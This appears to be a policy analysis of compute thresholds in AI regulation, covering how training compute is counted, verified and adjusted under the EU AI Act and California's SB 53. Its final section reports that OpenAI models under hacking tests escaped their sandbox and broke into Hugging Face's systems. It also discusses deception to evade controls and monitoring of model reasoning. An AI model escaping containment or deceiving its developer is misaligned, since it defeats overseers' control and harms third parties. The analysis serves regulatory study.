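Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a third of that is roughly 1.3 × 10^25. A firm that trained it on another 4 trillion tokens would use 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and have no new duties. With 6 trillion tokens, the firm would use 1.46 × 10^25 FLOP and become the provider of a model with systemic risk. It would then have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks, although its general documentation would need to cover only the modification.

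The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute when the model is larger. But the rule has an odd result for very large models. A firm could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama 3.1 405B without becoming a provider, while a new model trained with that much compute would be above the EU's upper threshold.

If the firm doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which a model of this size would use in training on only about 1.4 trillion more tokens. If the original developer keeps its total secret, a firm can therefore face duties that it would not have had if it had known the figure.

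The rule also does little about modifications that make a model more dangerous using little compute. In the running example, a modification that undid $78 million of safety work could bring back $980 million of expected harm while using far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach the limit and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

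The rule does not seem to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of that year's amendments, lists no change to it, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third limit. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but its description matches the July 2025 document, so these dates are probably mistakes rather than signs of a revision.

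American law has no equivalent. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, California's failed SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On the most natural reading, a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model is covered only if its own work reaches 10^26 operations. The engrossed Illinois bill lacks those words, which makes it easier to argue that the original training also counts toward the second firm's total.

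### Gaining ability without adding to the count

When a developer distills a large "teacher" model into a small "student", the EU count includes the computation used to train the student and, unless the teacher's outputs are public, the computation used to generate them. It excludes the computation used to train the teacher, which is usually by far the largest of the three.

For example, training a teacher model with 400 billion parameters might take 10^26 FLOP. Generating a trillion tokens for the student with that teacher takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes another 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's total under the law is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the EU's upper threshold, even though the student depends on a teacher whose training took ten times that threshold.

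One reason to leave out the teacher's training is that counting it would cover every small model distilled from the teacher, including weak ones that run on a phone. New York's original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The 2026 amendment removed that clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A compromise would be to cover a distilled model only if tests showed that it had kept the teacher's dangerous abilities.

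Developers can also reuse parts of existing models or enlarge a small trained model instead of training from scratch. The EU count includes the earlier training of any parameters that the new model inherits, so in principle reuse doesn't lower the count. The state laws are less clear about whether earlier training counts, especially if the parts came from another company.

Training operations are harder to count when several models work together without being merged. Fenwick describes an experiment in which researchers had six openly available models build on one another's answers. Together they beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of chatbot responses, although training each one had taken less than 10^26 FLOP. The laws count the operations used to train a model, and it isn't obvious that six models working together count as one.

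The largest gap in the training count is the computation a model performs when it is used. When the invented model writes an answer of 1,000 tokens, it performs about 2.4 × 10^14 operations. If it instead makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and picks the best, it performs a thousand times as many. The answer may be much better, but the training total stays the same. The same operations would count toward the EU total if the developer used the attempts as training data.

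### Laws that look only at training

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares threshold rules and finds that all of them apply duties according to training compute, and none attaches a duty to computation at the time of use. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 by reasoning for longer or trying many answers.

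The comparison, published in September 2026, covers only the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and a British code of practice that is not law. It omits the three American state laws, which would have strengthened the finding because they also use training compute as the trigger. But some rules concern use, such as California's required reports on internal use and the EU's power to designate a model partly for its number of business users.

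Ansari proposes adding controls where models run, while keeping training compute as a first filter. The paper rates twenty such controls, which monitor use, verify what a company is running or restrict what a model can do. One checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Cloud companies could verify the identity of customers who run models as well as those who train them, though this means handling a huge number of small requests and raises privacy problems.

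Fifteen of the twenty controls rely on technology that companies already use commercially, but this rating covers the underlying technology rather than a finished system for regulators. It also applies only if the company cooperates and the user has no more than moderate skill. None of the controls is adequate against a company backed by a powerful state, and fine-tuning can remove those built into the model. A second person rated seven of the controls and agreed with Ansari on five, which reasonably supports the ratings, though the check was small.

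For the developer in the running example, such controls would be part of safety investment. A law could require them for every covered model, but that wouldn't cover a small model below the threshold that becomes dangerous only when it runs for a long time. To address that model, the law would have to impose duties on whoever supplies the computing power.

### Who can check a developer's figure

Regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify a reported total.

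Under the EU's lower threshold, any provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources it used, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials can therefore question a developer that claims to be just below 10^25, though open-source models below 10^25 may be exempt. A developer that crosses 10^25 must report its total to two significant figures and explain its method, and it can be fined for failing to notify. The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

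In the American states, a developer below 10^26 operations has no duty to document its count. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the annual audits in Illinois as the first of their kind in US law, but they won't catch a developer that undercounts. Auditors will check whether a large frontier developer has followed its safety framework and published the required reports, and a company that wrongly claims to be below the threshold would not hire an auditor. An audit of the count would also have to cover companies somewhat below the threshold, perhaps every developer above 3 × 10^25.

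Cloud companies have better evidence, because their billing records already show how many chips a customer used, what kind and for how long. These records would show that the developer of the invented model used 7.7 million chip-hours, but not at what utilization. If utilization could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the pre-training total would be between 8.2 × 10^24 and 1.37 × 10^25 operations, a range too wide to settle a case near the threshold. But a claim of 3 × 10^24 would imply utilization of only 11%, and an official could reasonably ask why it was so low.

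The records also don't show what the chips were doing. Software can help distinguish training from other work by analyzing power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Power meters can reveal a large computing cluster even if the developer owns it, but can't by themselves distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation.

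Chips could in principle count training operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software can access them. Ansari's hardware study cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough chips had it. Even with a perfect meter, there would need to be an agreed way to exclude recalculation, safety tests and failed experiments.

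Employees may be the best check on a developer's count for now, because those who run a training job know roughly how large it was. SB 53 applies to a developer that exceeds 10^26 operations even if the developer hides the total, and it protects safety staff who report violations of the law.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer can also divide one training run among several data centers. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, Dean Ball argues that this could defeat rules requiring data centers to identify their largest customers. If the rules apply only to customers who use enough compute at one facility to train a covered model, a developer could stay below the limit by using three or four facilities.

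Dividing a training run doesn't reduce its compute, so a developer that uses 10^26 operations has the same duties whether it trains in one building or twenty. But dividing the run may help the developer avoid detection. Ball's argument is therefore much stronger against checks at individual facilities than against the threshold itself, and he says he isn't very worried about the leading companies hiding their compute this way.

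Counting by customer instead of by data center would remove the simplest version of the problem. Fenwick points out that President Biden's order applied its test for computing clusters to single data centers, while SB 1047 dropped that restriction. Under one proposal, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings when the total reached set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

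At 40% utilization, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100 chip-hours. If cloud companies reported only customers who exceeded that total, a developer could avoid being reported by using four companies for 17.5 million hours each. If the reporting limit were a tenth as high, the developer would need more than ten companies to stay under it. But a lower limit would produce many more false alarms, and somebody would still have to combine the reports. Customers who used different company names, or providers in different countries, would be harder to track.

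Technical limits may matter more than any of these rules. Data centers training one model have to exchange updates constantly, and distance slows the exchange. When Ball wrote, it was unclear whether a large run could work across different companies' facilities or different kinds of chips. He expected progress because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it, including developers who can't get enough electricity at one site. As training across sites gets easier, it will become a weaker sign that a developer is hiding something, and officials will need records from every site even to confirm an honest developer's total.

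## Adjusting the line as algorithms improve

A compute threshold goes out of date even if officials count training operations perfectly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. A threshold that covers every model with a particular dangerous ability this year may miss several models with that ability next year.

### How fast an ability falls below the line

An algorithmic efficiency gain is a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Let *g* be the gain in one year, so that an ability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g* a year from now. The compute it requires falls to a threshold *T* after

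$$t = \frac{\ln(C/T)}{\ln(g)}\ \text{years}$$

An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will therefore need only 10^25 after ln(10)/ln(*g*) years.

| Yearly gain, *g* | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 1 year | 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 60 | 7 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

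Abilities well above the threshold today don't stay there long either. One that now takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP will need only 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, after a year if *g* is 3, or after about six months if *g* is 10.

In the running example, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP next year will be as capable, and so as dangerous, as one trained with *g* × 10^26 FLOP today. The efficient safety spending on a model of that size therefore rises by ln(*g*)/*k* a year, which is $22 million at *g* = 3 and $46 million at *g* = 10. With a fixed threshold, the flat minimum of $78 million would soon be too low for every covered model. If the regulator instead divided the threshold by *g* each year, a model at the threshold would always have the same capability, and $78 million would remain the efficient amount to spend on it.

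Regulators can't keep lowering the threshold forever. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that compute rules would probably become unworkable once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A chip that sustained 10^14 FLOP/s for a year would perform about 3 × 10^21 operations. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today could be trained within a year on that chip about nine years from now at *g* = 3, four and a half years at *g* = 10 and two and a half years at *g* = 60.

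### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 a year

The range from 3 to 60 is Barnett's summary of published estimates. A year earlier, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) used only the figure of 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The wider range also draws on Scher (2025) and Ho (2026).

The basic calculation is simple. A researcher picks a score on some test and finds the least compute that reached it at two dates. If the amounts are *C*₁ and *C*₂ and the dates are *y* years apart, then

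$$g = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{1/y}$$

The estimate of *g*, the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year, depends heavily on which models are compared. Llama-3 8B came out a little over seven months after Falcon 180B and outperformed it with about a fifth of the compute, which gives a *g* of about 15. But Falcon 180B may have been inefficient for its time. If another model could have matched it in 2023 with half the compute, *g* would be between 4 and 5.

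Secrecy adds more error. Suppose the estimates show a tenfold fall in one year, but each total could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The true fall could be anywhere from 2.5-fold to 40-fold. Measuring over three years narrows the range for the yearly fall to between about 6-fold and 16-fold, but this is an average and may miss a recent change.

Researchers also have to decide which improvements to include. Many measure efficiency by a model's loss after initial training, which leaves out what later training adds. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published figures that show how much this can matter. The table gives his figures for OpenAI's models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The ability scores come from a version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic uses internally.

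| Model | Loss after initial training | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss alone would show almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3, although o3 scores 22 points higher. Efficiency doesn't account for the whole gain, because reinforcement learning uses additional training compute and reasoning models use more compute to answer each question.

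The rate of algorithmic improvement may be rising. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) describes a slide from Anthropic's presentation to investors that plots a "compute multiplier" for initial training from July 2024 to October 2026. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said in the presentation that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers accumulate. Two improvements with multipliers of 4 and 1.5 would therefore cut the compute to a sixth.

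Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, reads the curve as faster than exponential, meaning that *g* grows every year. If *g* were 3, then 6, then 12, the compute needed for an ability would fall 216-fold in three years instead of 27-fold. But the slide's vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote describes the points as approximate and purely illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thinks the footnote empties the chart of content, while a former Anthropic employee considers it routine legal wording. The chart is some evidence that gains are speeding up, but nobody can calculate *g* from it. (The share offering also mentions a more than fourfold rise in "compute efficiency", but that figure measures revenue per unit of compute.)

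For a regulator, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency per year is probably a sensible low estimate. A 60-fold yearly gain may describe some ability over some short period, but it's hard to believe that it could last. After three years at that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today would need only about two and a half times as much compute as was used to train T5-Small, a model with 60 million parameters.

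### The Claude models below 10^26

On the same day that Kaplan published those figures, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Some of these models were well below that threshold, and some advanced the frontier of AI ability. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

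This is the clearest evidence so far that a fixed threshold can miss models at the frontier. A developer covered by California's SB 53 has to publish a transparency report for a model above 10^26 operations, but not for one below. The developer also has to report serious accidents involving models above the threshold. For models below it, the bill only encourages reporting, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill. Anthropic can still do more than the law requires.

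McCandlish also said that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the threshold. This claim is harder to assess, because the incident involved OpenAI's models and McCandlish acknowledged not having other developers' training data. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident might have excluded it anyway.

IT之家's account of the disclosure gives no total for any model, doesn't name the models above 10^26 FLOP, and leaves unclear whether the totals include reinforcement learning or the generation of training data. "Most" could describe a company whose largest model used 10^27 FLOP and whose many smaller models used far less, or one with a single model slightly over the line.

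It is therefore possible, though not easy, to reconcile the disclosure with the common claim that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP. David Sacks's remark that 10^25 FLOP is about 100 times less than the leading models use implies the same figure, but he didn't develop those models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for initial training to continue the trend in OpenAI's earlier models, but OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of 2025. By late 2026, some companies could probably carry out such a run. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so those rivals may well use more compute for models of similar ability.

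If Anthropic's models are typical, however, forecasts of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 are too high, and the American laws cover fewer frontier models than their drafters expected. McCandlish uses the disclosure to support Anthropic's proposal to start the threshold at 10^25, and accepts that this could affect Anthropic more than most developers. A tenfold cut would keep frontier models covered for only a limited time. A developer that can build a frontier model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP today could build an equally capable one below 10^25 in about a year and a half at *g* = 3, or in eight months at *g* = 10.

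### Two drifts in opposite directions

Better algorithms allow capable models to be trained with less compute than a fixed threshold, but growing training runs also push ordinary models over it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Suppose a company far behind the frontier uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP for its largest model today and quadruples that every year. In three years it will use 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP and have to comply with the American laws, although it will be no closer to the frontier.

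The two drifts have led people to recommend opposite changes. Erben and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Anthropic recommends lowering the American states' threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.

The drifts do not necessarily cancel out. Even if the number of covered models stayed manageable, the law would cover a large, inefficient model and miss a small, efficient one with the same abilities. Raising the threshold to shorten the list would also exempt more of the efficient models.

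The companies that gradually cross the line may not be harmless, either. At *g* = 3, the lagging company's model, trained with 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, would be ordinary compared with its rivals' models but as capable as one trained with about 5 × 10^27 FLOP today.

### Who can change the number

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold. The Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, so it changes only when the Commission amends it. The lower threshold of 10^23 should be easier to change, because it appears only in the Commission's own guidelines.

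California has twice considered giving officials a similar power. *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, starting by January 1, 2027. If the agency missed that first deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force until it acted, according to the bill's text in AGORA.

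SB 53 originally let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Lawmakers removed this power in September 2025 as one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year and send recommendations to the legislature. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The expert report that SB 53 was based on had called for thresholds that officials could update as the technology changed, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

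A recommendation has no effect until the legislature passes a bill, and a California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. A threshold that was right when the department wrote its report would by then be three times too high if *g* = 3, or ten times too high if *g* = 10. The legislature can make a bill take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds majority in both houses.

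There is a fair argument for keeping the decision with lawmakers. Lowering a threshold puts legal duties and possible fines on companies that had none, and an official who could choose any number would have great power over the industry. A legislature could limit that power by letting the agency move the threshold only between, say, 10^25 and 10^26, and requiring it to publish its reasons. At *g* = 3, lawmakers would have to revisit that range after about two years. Requiring the agency to decide every year, even if it changes nothing, would also make neglect harder to hide.

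### Automatic and relative lines

An automatic rule avoids delay and discretion, but it can easily follow the wrong measure. SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have risen with inflation from 2026, reaching about $109 million after three adjustments at 3% inflation. But a dollar buys more compute every year and better algorithms make each operation more productive, so the threshold should have fallen.

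Another option is to set the threshold at a share of the largest training run. This keeps the list of covered companies short and does not add companies just because their training runs grow with the trend. Suppose the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP and grows fourfold a year, and the threshold is always a tenth of it. The threshold would rise from 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP in three years. A threshold that started at the same level but tracked a constant level of ability at *g* = 3 would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1,700 times lower.

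A relative threshold works poorly given what McCandlish disclosed. If one company trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and Anthropic matched its performance with 8 × 10^25, the Claude model would be exempt because Anthropic was more efficient. One very large run would also raise the threshold for every other developer. As with Hooker's yearly list of the top models, developers couldn't be sure in advance where the threshold would be.

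### An index worked over three years

To hold ability constant, officials could choose a reference level, such as the average score of models trained with about 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027. Each year they would find the least training compute any developer had used to match that score, and make that amount the next year's threshold. The figures below are invented, and imply that algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient each year on average.

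| Year | Least compute that matched the reference (FLOP) | Threshold based on last year's result | The same threshold divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 8 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 2029 | 3 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 |

The simple version in the third column misses the most efficient model in all three years. This is bound to happen when algorithms improve, because officials don't learn that a smaller model can be dangerous until somebody has trained one. The version in the last column allows in advance for a threefold gain in efficiency. It covers the efficient models of 2027 and 2029 but misses the one in 2028, when the gain was fivefold.

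Covering those two models would be worth $268 million in the running example. If testing and audits cost $5 million per model, the benefit of dividing by 3 would exceed its cost as long as it brought in no more than 53 models over the three years, including the two dangerous ones.

Officials may not have the data the index needs, since the most efficient models are by definition the smaller ones. The EU could request this data, but the American states don't require developers below 10^26 operations to document their compute totals. The reference test could also become unreliable if its questions leaked into training data. Small models would then appear more capable than they are, and the threshold would fall too far.

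Developers would also need some certainty. A law could apply the threshold in force on the day a training run begins, so that later changes wouldn't affect a model already in training. Announcing each new threshold several months ahead would help developers plan, but the threshold would then be based on a slightly older measurement.

At some point it would make sense to stop lowering the threshold. If better defenses cut the harm that a model with the reference ability could do by 90%, the loss from leaving such a model uncovered would fall from $134 million to $48 million. A duty costing $5 million would then be worthwhile only if at least one in ten newly covered models had that ability, instead of one in 27.

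### Whether limits on compute slow the algorithms

All of these rules take *g* as given. A government might instead try to reduce it, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. To find out how much they need, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations in initial training that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Where the original paper on an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett added up the operations used in its experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

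Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The American threshold is 2.5 million times higher. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, needed hardware with a combined speed of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s but hardly any total compute.

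Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. Limiting researchers to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, roughly 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting them to eight Nvidia H100 chips. The thresholds in force are at least 100 times higher than the GPT-2 cap, and they trigger duties rather than forbid anything, so they are very unlikely to be slowing research on algorithms.

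Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, though. If the innovations above the cap saved the most compute, a cap would slow progress more than the count suggests. The totals also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and the study doesn't cover later training or the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. However, researchers under a cap would plan their experiments more carefully, so some of the innovations it appears to rule out might still happen.

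The total compute used to develop algorithmic innovations is also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) among innovations that used more than a negligible amount. If that continues, the median innovation will use 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow progress. Barnett estimates that 10^24 FLOP is a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

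Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments wanting to delay AI by more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research directly. Officials might track the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interview them about their work. This would be far more intrusive than a compute threshold, and researchers could move abroad. It would also be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

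### California's proposed cap on AI-run research

The November 2026 report that Governor Newsom commissioned, titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* according to UA.News, proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The Governor describes recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Unlike a threshold on training compute, which applies to one model at a time, this cap would act on the process that makes the next models more efficient.

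As Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains it, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged that the risk had become unacceptable, it could limit that share. Even if the state never set a limit, the reports would give officials early warning that *g* might be about to rise.

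Capping AI-run research at 1% of a company's compute might considerably slow research that needs large experiments, while leaving research that needs only small ones almost untouched. A company with 500,000 H100 chips running at 40% utilization would perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in a quarter, so the cap would allow 1.6 × 10^25 for AI-run research. That is enough to repeat the transformer experiments almost 400,000 times, but to run only about 16 experiments at the 10^24 FLOP that Barnett projects for 2028. The AI systems' own reasoning would also count toward the cap.

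Because the cap is a share of the company's total computing power, it would loosen as the company bought more chips. If that total tripled in a year, the allowance would triple too, slightly outpacing growth in the computing power an innovation requires. An absolute limit would avoid this, but officials would have to keep revising it, as they do with a compute threshold.

Wiblin points out that the law would also need a definition of AI research that companies couldn't evade by relabeling their work. If an engineer approves each experiment that an AI system designs and runs, a company might call the research human-led. It's unclear whether the cap would count only the compute AI systems use for reasoning or also the compute used by the experiments they run, which could be most of the total.

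A cap also doesn't determine where the freed computing power goes. A company could use it for a larger training run, so the cap would reduce one source of progress but add to another. IFP, a think tank, has proposed a version that addresses this problem. Once automated research passed a threshold that experts considered dangerous, the government would give companies incentives to move computing power and staff to running existing models for customers, or to research that makes automation safer or society more resilient. Incentives would be weaker than a cap, but they would give companies less reason to disguise their research.

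McCandlish, too, wants rules to account for how fast AI is accelerating research. But political support for a cap is uncertain. When Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned its standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown power, but not the cap, according to Wiblin. The legislature returns on December 7, and companies might challenge the resulting laws in court as limits on free speech or as attempts to regulate beyond the state's borders.

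Timing may be the bigger obstacle. Wiblin cites evidence that AI systems could begin doing essentially all the work of developing their successors by summer 2027, but an ordinary bill would not take effect until January 2028. The governor could call a special session, where a simple majority could pass the law, but it would still not take effect until about three months after the session ended.

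## Checking whether the law changed what developers do

California's SB 53 had been in force for less than eleven months when the state's November 2026 report proposed replacing much of it. In February, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had said it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Judging its effectiveness means comparing what developers did with what they would have done without the law, which nobody can observe directly.

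### What would count as evidence

The absence of a disaster is very weak evidence that a law changed what developers do. In the running example, a developer that spends only up to its private stopping point leaves a 0.2% chance of disaster per model, and spending at the efficient level lowers that chance to 0.02%. Among 50 such models, the chance of seeing no disaster is about 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. Even a law that closed the whole gap between the two levels of spending would therefore make that outcome only slightly more likely.

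A regulator has to look instead at things that change earlier.

| Evidence | What would suggest that the law worked | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | Developers spend more than they would have chosen to | Mostly not |
| Length of testing | More time between the end of training and release | Release dates are, but the end of training usually isn't |
| Releases delayed or cancelled | More of them, for safety reasons | Only if the developer announces them or somebody leaks them |
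| Difference across the line | More safety work on models just above 10^26 operations than on those just below | Mostly not, because developers rarely publish training totals |
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports | New commitments that cost money | Yes |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Problems found and fixed before release | No |

The last two rows come from SB 53. The transparency reports include the results of safety assessments, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The summaries of internal use are confidential, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes.

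Public documents are the weakest evidence that developers changed what they do, because the law requires developers to write them. A developer that spent $2 million on paperwork and nothing extra on testing would look fully compliant.

Safety spending is the most direct evidence, but it is hard to define. For example, protecting a model from thieves serves the public but also protects the company's trade secrets. If officials began asking for safety budgets, the developer in the running example could relabel $20 million of existing security work as safety and appear to have raised its safety spending from $32 million to $52 million.

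Testing time is easier to check, but a developer that automates its tests might run twice as many in half the time. A release can also be delayed because the company is short of chips. It would help to know which tests the developer ran and what it changed because of the results.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. California's position was that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), though many people would expect an AI safety law to cover such an event.

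*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the fullest legal explanation. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. An incident must meet three conditions at once to count as this kind.

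One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against the developer. OpenAI's models got around their restrictions and looked for the test answers, which might count as deception. But they may simply have used every means available, and public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading seems closer to the law's wording.

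Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the financial damage was limited and the link to any future mass-casualty event is remote.

A penalty is much less likely if three uncertain conditions must all hold instead of one. Suppose a developer's lawyers estimate that the conditions have a 70%, 70% and 30% chance of holding, and treat them as independent. The chance that all three hold is then about 15%. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the developer would expect to lose at most about $150,000 by staying silent, even if the state was certain to find out. Officials would also often need the report to tell whether the conditions hold.

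Moving the company would not have helped, since New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way.

### Was the compute line to blame?

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the compute threshold instead. This is possible in principle, because the duty to report covers only models above the threshold, and OpenAI does not appear to have published compute totals for the models involved.

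An incident is reportable only if it involves a model above the compute threshold and meets the law's definition of an incident. If every model involved was below 10^26, a better definition would not have made the incident reportable. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have made no difference if at least one model was already above 10^26. Arnold and Llerena analyze only the definition.

Public accounts of California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, suggest that it recommends changing the definition of a reportable incident rather than supporting McCandlish's position. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin describes a proposal to make any loss of control reportable, whether or not anyone is hurt. CalMatters lists wider incident reporting among the recommendations, and the Governor of California presents it as one of the main changes. None of these proposals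 depends on changing the compute threshold.

The instructions behind the report fit this reading. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed in September, cites AI agents' attempts to defeat security protocols as background. It asked agencies how to expand reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. The full report may also criticize the compute threshold, but these accounts don't support the claim that it blames the threshold for the Hugging Face case.

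Wiener's criticism of the law also seems to concern its duties more than its compute threshold. In July, he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, but by September, according to Pho, he was calling the choice of a narrower law a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so returning to it would have changed what developers had to do much more than which models the law covered.

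### What the incident shows about the law

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is partly meant to ease this dilemma by producing information about risks that later laws can use.

By that standard, the law did badly in July. The public learned of the break-in from statements by Hugging Face on July 16 and OpenAI on July 21, and SB 53 didn't clearly require either one. Officials may have known more, since an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED.

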